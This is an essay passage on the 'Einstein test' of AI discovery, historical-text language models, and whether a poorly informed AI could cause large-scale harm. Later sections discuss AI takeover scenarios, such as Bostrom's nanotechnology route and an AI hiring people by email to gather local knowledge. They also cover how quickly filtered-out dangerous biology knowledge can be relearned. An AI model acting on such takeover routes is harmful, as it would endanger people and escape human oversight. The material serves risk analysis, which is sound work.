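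Physicists have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment that favours one of them. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal in November 2026, developed with GPT-6 Astra using about 400 million tokens (short pieces of text). He claims that it gives finite answers where calculations usually give infinities, and that it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which supplied the computing power, praised the perseverance behind the work, but Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had caused, and Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Even if the mathematics is right, the proposal only adds another candidate, and observations have not yet ruled any out.

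### The Einstein test

One can study how far reasoning goes beyond the available data by giving a machine the knowledge of an earlier time and seeing whether it makes the next discovery. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose this as a test of whether an AI could become superintelligent. The main example is special relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and light from 1905, and the test goes roughly as follows:

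1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it, and a committee checks that nothing in the training favours a particular answer.
2. The committee chooses a discovery and assembles everything people knew before it, leaving out anything later.
3. The system trains on this material and receives the questions that puzzled scientists at the time, such as how light behaves.
4. It may ask for the results of experiments, and a separate team supplies them if people could have done the experiments then.
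5. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or includes it.

The questions mustn't suggest that an answer exists, and the system must be free to give up. Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries that depended on luck, such as penicillin, or on exhaustive search, as they say the periodic table did. Allowing the system to order experiments is a sensible concession to titotal's point about Cavendish, since Einstein had access to experiments too. The system resembles the AD 600 genius moved to a much later date, and it also knows a great deal, because it may read more of the science of its time than any human could.

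Demis Hassabis proposed a version with general relativity at an AI meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he would give a machine all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find the theory that Einstein completed in 1915. He expects an AI to pass within the next decade. The website Mentat reports that on another occasion he used special relativity as the example and said that current systems "clearly can't" do it.

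Zahavy, who works at Hassabis's company, doubts that language models could pass. He argues that they are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and increasingly good at deduction (deriving consequences from assumptions), but that Einstein needed abduction (inventing a new explanation). Data alone could not have led Einstein to general relativity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals gravitational mass, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* adds that Zahavy attributes the new explanation to imagined physical experience, such as Einstein's thought of a falling person who no longer feels gravity.

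If Zahavy is right about the history, it supports Yudkowsky's claim as much as it counts against language models. Einstein found general relativity with very little evidence that a new theory was needed, so a shortage of new data need not stop a sufficiently good reasoner. But he started with Maxwell's equations, Newton's mechanics and precise measurements of mass, and the webcam provides none of these. His case shows how much someone can infer from few new observations when they already have many old ones.

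The choice of 1911 also makes Hassabis's test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity four years earlier, in 1907, so the machine could read about it. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. Much of the remaining work was a search for the right equations. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to them, but rejected them because they mistakenly believed that the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake, and a machine that checked its algebra well might have avoided the delay. A cut-off before 1907 would also test whether the machine could come up with the idea that acceleration mimics gravity.

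### Models that have read only old texts

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on old writing. The table lists each model's size and what its training text could have included about relativity.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends | Relativity already in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Hla's model | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | before 1900 | neither theory |
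| History LLMs | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | about 1913 | special relativity and early work on the general theory |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 | both theories |

Hla's model has come closest to taking the Einstein test. AI Productivity, a technology website, reports that he filtered out references to Einstein, quantum mechanics and other physics from after 1900. After the general training, Hla trained the model on about 2,600 physics texts by authors such as Newton, Faraday and Maxwell, and then on some 53,000 questions with answers. He gave it the experimental observations that had led physicists to the new theories. According to Mentat, it had flashes of insight, once concluding that light must consist of disconnected pieces, much like Einstein's light quanta. It also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. A model that produces many answers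 will sometimes produce a good one by accident, so a few striking sentences are weak evidence of discovery unless somebody also counts the bad answers.

The *History LLMs* project trained a family of models on newspapers, books, letters and government documents. *History LLMs* describes the models as having the outlook of the years before the First World War. That would make them useful to historians, and their knowledge of physics would also suit a test similar to Hassabis's.

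talkie can't take a relativity test because its training text comes from a time when both theories were well known. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe other ways to see how far it can go beyond what it has read. They measured how surprising it found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of this may come from unfamiliar words and not from unforeseen events.

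They also asked whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. The models were given a few example Python programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. The best result involved a cipher that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet. Given the program that encodes a message, talkie inferred the one that decodes it, though it only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign.

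The novelist Robin Sloan asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond in some way to George Boole's logic. Its answer was no, on the grounds that the principles of logic have nothing to do with electricity. In 1937 Claude Shannon showed that circuits do correspond to Boole's logic, and digital computers depend on that correspondence. Sloan concedes that the question was unfair, because nobody had trained talkie to reason at length before it answered.

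Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design trained on the modern web. On average, talkie did worse, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. Bad scanning probably explains some of the remaining gap. In a controlled experiment using the same amount of computation, training a model on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30% of the benefit of training it on human transcriptions.

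### Later knowledge leaking in

Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult. A library may give a modern book the wrong date, or an old book may have a new introduction. Levine and colleagues used a program to remove documents that contained anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal, and the current version has some about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Modern AI models also helped train talkie for conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in the practice chats, so either could have passed on modern assumptions.

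Removing every later document might not remove every hint of relativity. In an online discussion of such models, eqmvii listed footnotes, annotations and misfiled documents as possible leaks. The writer Gwern suggested a less obvious one, that people may have preserved and scanned certain old papers because they later turned out to be on the right track towards relativity. Even a correctly dated archive would then contain a hint. Hla's selection of physics texts raises the same worry, since we now know that Maxwell's work led to Einstein's and that the work of many of his contemporaries led nowhere.

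*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids the cost of training a new model by testing existing language models on known discoveries, rewritten as puzzles without their technical terms. But these models have probably read about the discoveries and may recognize the solutions despite the rewording. The Einstein test is more convincing because the training data should not contain the answer.

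Leaks can only help a model, so they cast doubt on a success but can't explain a failure. At present, a failure could also be due to the models' small size. Hla's model has less than a sixth as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, which is itself small by the standards of 2025. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system might fail because the texts of an earlier period are too few or too poor, and that the same system might still make equally important discoveries from today's data.

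## Whether a system that knows little could be dangerous

A system that has to wait for slow or scarce observations could stay ignorant for a long time. Some people think it would be harmless in the meantime, however well it reasoned. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. Harm on a large scale takes a plan that works.
2. Such a plan works only if the planner has detailed knowledge of people, machines and institutions.
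3. Much of this knowledge is local, or nobody has written it down, or people can get it only by trial and error.
4. So a system that lacks this knowledge, and can't get it in time, is no threat.

The conclusion wouldn't follow without the words "and can't get it in time", because an ignorant system could become well informed within days.

### The case for the objection

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that chess has misled people about superintelligence. Chess programs and AlphaGo Zero have exact rules to work from, and can always improve with better algorithms and more computing power. Inventing a technology or running an organization depends at least as much on knowledge as on either of these. Computing power can be used for anything, but knowledge can't, since knowing a lot about French literature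 doesn't help anyone design a rocket. Lee therefore expects the best AI for designing rockets to come from companies that already know about rockets. Armies and arms manufacturers know most about making weapons, and he thinks they are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI.

Lee compares believers in an all-conquering superintelligence to the central planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticized in 1945. Hayek argued that nobody could plan an economy from the centre, because the necessary knowledge was scattered among millions of people. Some of that knowledge is in a form that nobody could explain. A factory may run on settings that its engineers found by trial decades ago, and its present owners may not know why the settings work.

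Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) that intelligence alone can't solve problems, and he calls the belief that it can "thinkism". He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading and thinking about all the existing scientific literature, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Somebody has to do more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly (2017) later listed the claim that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions that he thought had no evidence behind them.

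History gives the objection some support. The Manhattan Project had many of the best physicists alive but still needed more than 100,000 workers and about three years to produce an atomic bomb. And if Henrich is right about the "collective brain", we can't infer from humanity's power that one brilliant mind would be powerful by itself.

### Harm that needs little knowledge

Large-scale harm doesn't always require a successful plan. Thalidomide's makers didn't know what the drug could do to a fetus, and as a result it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in the late 1950s and early 1960s. An ignorant system could do similar harm if enough people trusted it. For example, the AD 600 genius might argue brilliantly for bleeding patients who have a fever. AlphaZero is superhuman at board games but harmless, partly because people don't consult it about anything else.

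Defenders of the objection can reply that they only meant deliberate harm. But large-scale deliberate harm doesn't always require modern knowledge. In the 440s, Attila's armies destroyed many cities in the Balkans, and he knew no more about chemistry or electricity than the genius does. The example shows that the knowledge of AD 600 was enough for a person with an army to do such harm, though not that someone could do it with no knowledge at all, since Attila knew a lot about horses, sieges and the men he led.

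If Patel is right that power comes mainly from authority and trust, having no followers might limit the genius more than its ignorance does. That would be a reason to think the genius harmless at first, but it would apply equally to a well-informed machine that nobody obeyed. That reason would also no longer apply if people put the genius in charge of something.

A better reasoner might also need less knowledge for the same plan. Lee doubts Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence could use nanotechnology to take over the world, because he expects such an invention to take years of trial and error in the physical world. When Lee raised this in an interview, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could search many possible designs for one that would work even if some measurements were wrong. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them. Lee was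 not convinced. He notes that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light-bulb filament, and he expects a good idea to be only a small part of the work.

Bostrom's reply seems right about uncertainties the designer knows about. An engineer who isn't sure how strong a batch of steel is can use twice as much. But an engineer who has never heard of metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated loads, won't think to allow for it. A robust design therefore reduces the need for precise measurements more than the need for general knowledge, and the AD 600 genius has little of either.

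### Reading and experimenting

Although much useful knowledge is local, unwritten or obtainable only by trial, a great deal is written down, and a machine can take that in far faster than a person can. A rough calculation with illustrative round numbers shows how large the difference in speed is.

English Wikipedia has roughly 5 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 38 years to read it. Five billion words is nearly 7 billion tokens, so a data centre that processed a million tokens a second would finish in less than two hours.

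Suppose that a project needs ten experiments, that each takes six months, and that nobody can design the next one until the last has finished. The experiments take 60 months however fast the scientist thinks. If human scientists also need a month to think after each experiment, they take 70 months, so a machine that thinks instantly would take only 14% less time.

The objection is therefore weak when the knowledge is already recorded and stronger when somebody still has to gather it, though both cases have complications.

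Language models process text quickly, but Lee observes that they often have to read thousands of documents on a topic before they start to understand it. The genius is supposed to learn much better than that, but Lee doubts that even a very good learner could gain much from reading alone. A student who has reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading another 180, because those books mostly repeat what she already knows.

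*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives a reason to think that existing records contain more than people have found in them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. People also had lenses for more than 2,000 years before they used them to discover cells. A better thinker might have combined the pieces sooner. This is plausible, though hindsight makes such discoveries look easier than they were.

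Another example in *Think Twice* gives less reason to expect much from a system that knows little. About half the people in one study recognized Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information. The paper uses this result to suggest that scientific breakthroughs might take less data than we expect. But the people in the study had presumably seen pictures of Napoleon before. Like Einstein, they could build on what they already knew, and the AD 600 genius doesn't have that knowledge.

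*Think Twice* also lists four ways to speed up experiments: doing each one faster, getting more out of each one, doing several at once and choosing better ones. If the ten experiments in the calculation were independent, a laboratory could run them all together and finish in six months. If the machine chose so well that three successive experiments were enough, it would finish in eighteen months. But running experiments in parallel takes more laboratories and staff, and choosing good ones takes knowledge, because somebody who has never heard of bacteria can't easily guess which experiment on bacteria to do next.

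Kelly thinks the slow metabolism of a cell sets a limit that no intelligence can remove. *Think Twice* suggests building chemical networks that imitate cells but run faster. Kelly had largely anticipated this. He pointed out that scientists have to check any model of a cell against real cells, and those checks can go only as fast as the cells do.

Kelly quotes a prediction that a superhuman AI would solve protein folding within hours. In 2020 the AI program AlphaFold became very good at predicting the shapes of proteins. It had learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century. AlphaFold supports Kelly's view that somebody had to do the experiments, but it also shows how much a machine can learn from the results.

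Machines can also learn from people's experience on a scale that no person can match. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a sceptic, gives the example of an old doctor who has seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, or about 100,000 appointments. The UK's National Health Service deals with roughly that many people in 3.6 hours. A program that learned from all its records for one year would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical practice.

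The program would still lack some of what the old doctor knows. One year of records can't show what happens to a patient over the next twenty years. The records also include only the treatments that doctors chose to give, and they omit whatever the doctors noticed but didn't write down.

Some local knowledge is available to anyone who asks for it. MIRI notes that an AI with an internet connection could send emails, make phone calls and hire people. It could presumably hire someone to find out how a particular office or factory works, but it would then depend on people who may refuse, make mistakes or become suspicious. Copies of an AI can share what they learn, so only one copy has to find out each fact, but sharing doesn't make the original experiment or enquiry any faster.

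### Deep Ignorance

Nobody has built the AD 600 genius, but researchers have built models that are ignorant of a particular subject. The best-known experiment of this kind concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, and which developers can't recall once they release them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would stay ignorant of it.

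"Deep Ignorance" trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a filter searched every document for terms connected with biological threats and kept those with fewer than two such terms, about 92% of the total. The strict version removed the rest. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

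O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover subjects related to biological threats, but the answers are fairly harmless in themselves. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

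The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and, as intended, worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no noticeable loss. A model can therefore lack one kind of knowledge while keeping the abilities it gets from the rest of its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested how well this ignorance lasted by training the models further on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted learning this material more than ten times as well as models whose knowledge had been suppressed only after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not weaken the filtered models' ignorance, but it soon undid the suppression in the other models.

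But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models originally read, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much. They think a shortage of good text on the subject may hinder relearning more than a shortage of computing power. Creating the datasets and test they used cost over $200,000.

Their last finding, that filtered models could still use information they were given, bears most directly on the objection. They made 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary.

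This is good evidence that a model can use facts it has never learned, but the task was easy. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that anyone with the summary could answer them. The models only had to find an answer in a short passage, which is much easier than carrying out a complicated project. The models were also weaker than others of their size. A superb reasoner would probably do more with the same passage, but the experiment can't show how much.

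### Later experiments on withheld knowledge

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They found that removing individual words and phrases worked better than removing whole documents. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, but filtering did not lower its scores in subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as a type of bacteria.

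Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which seems to favour the objection, because it means that being good at everything else doesn't make up for not having learned medicine. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models that learn from proteins instead of words. They withheld viral proteins from some models' training data and compared models of different sizes. When predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained as much from being larger as the unfiltered ones did for non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins.

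However, further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing time cost only about $80, even for the largest model. The system therefore remained ignorant only until someone trained it on the missing data.

Marosi and Antal (2026) ran what is probably the most informative experiment on how long ignorance lasts, reported in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models to predict the next move in recorded chess games, and for some models they left out all training on how to respond to check, an attack on a player's king. These models often chose illegal moves that ignored the check. But in positions with at least two legal replies, the legal reply that a model rated highest was the one actually played in 64% of cases, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance. The models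 had therefore learned a lot about good replies to check from the rest of chess.

When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training, the models reached a fixed level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3–7.5% if a short period of preparation is included. Models that had progressed further on everything else needed less data.

To test whether any new rule would have been this easy to learn, Marosi and Antal scrambled the correct replies according to a fixed scheme. A new model learned the scrambled rule as easily as the real one. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so their general knowledge helped mainly with things that fitted it.

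If this holds more widely, a strong reasoner would quickly fill gaps in subjects that connect with what it already knows. The AD 600 genius might find much of chemistry easy because chemistry would explain familiar facts about cooking, dyeing and metalwork. The genius would get no such help with arbitrary facts, such as a password or the name of the person who has the key. Lee's argument depends on local facts of this kind.

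Chess is a narrow domain, so relying on this result alone would be risky. But Marosi and Antal found something similar when they withheld a programming language from a 7-billion-parameter text model. They conclude that filtering delays a capability and that making up for the missing data gets easier as models improve.

It isn't clear that larger models always relearn with less training, though. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. The difference may come partly from their methods, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of original training, while Rathi and Radford gave more to the larger ones.

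Developers may also be able to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. To catch up, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. Ignorance can therefore last longer when someone takes steps to preserve it than when a system merely hasn't learned something yet.

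Keeping all the relevant information out of a model's training data is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how developers must choose between leaving some dangerous material in and removing useful material with it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether a model can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless text alone. If it can, a system that knows less than an expert about a dangerous subject may still be able to work out what it needs.

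All these experiments withhold knowledge that people have already recorded, so they don't test how a system would cope when it needs knowledge that nobody has. That case matters most for Kelly's argument.

### Models that already know a great deal

The objection is about a system that reasons superbly before it has learned much about the world. Developers have built their most capable models in the opposite order, starting by training a model on an enormous amount of text. Rathi and Radford write that the model acquires capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" in this stage. Most of the training to reason at length comes afterwards. Even after filtering, the text covers medicine, law, engineering, computer security and a vast amount of human behaviour.

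These models already have most of the recorded knowledge that the AD 600 genius would have to find, so the objection does not apply to them, even if it applies to the genius. This knowledge is one reason why companies set safety thresholds for what a model can help people do. The models still lack much local and unwritten knowledge, and they can't know the results of experiments that nobody has done. But these gaps also limit human experts, who can still be dangerous.
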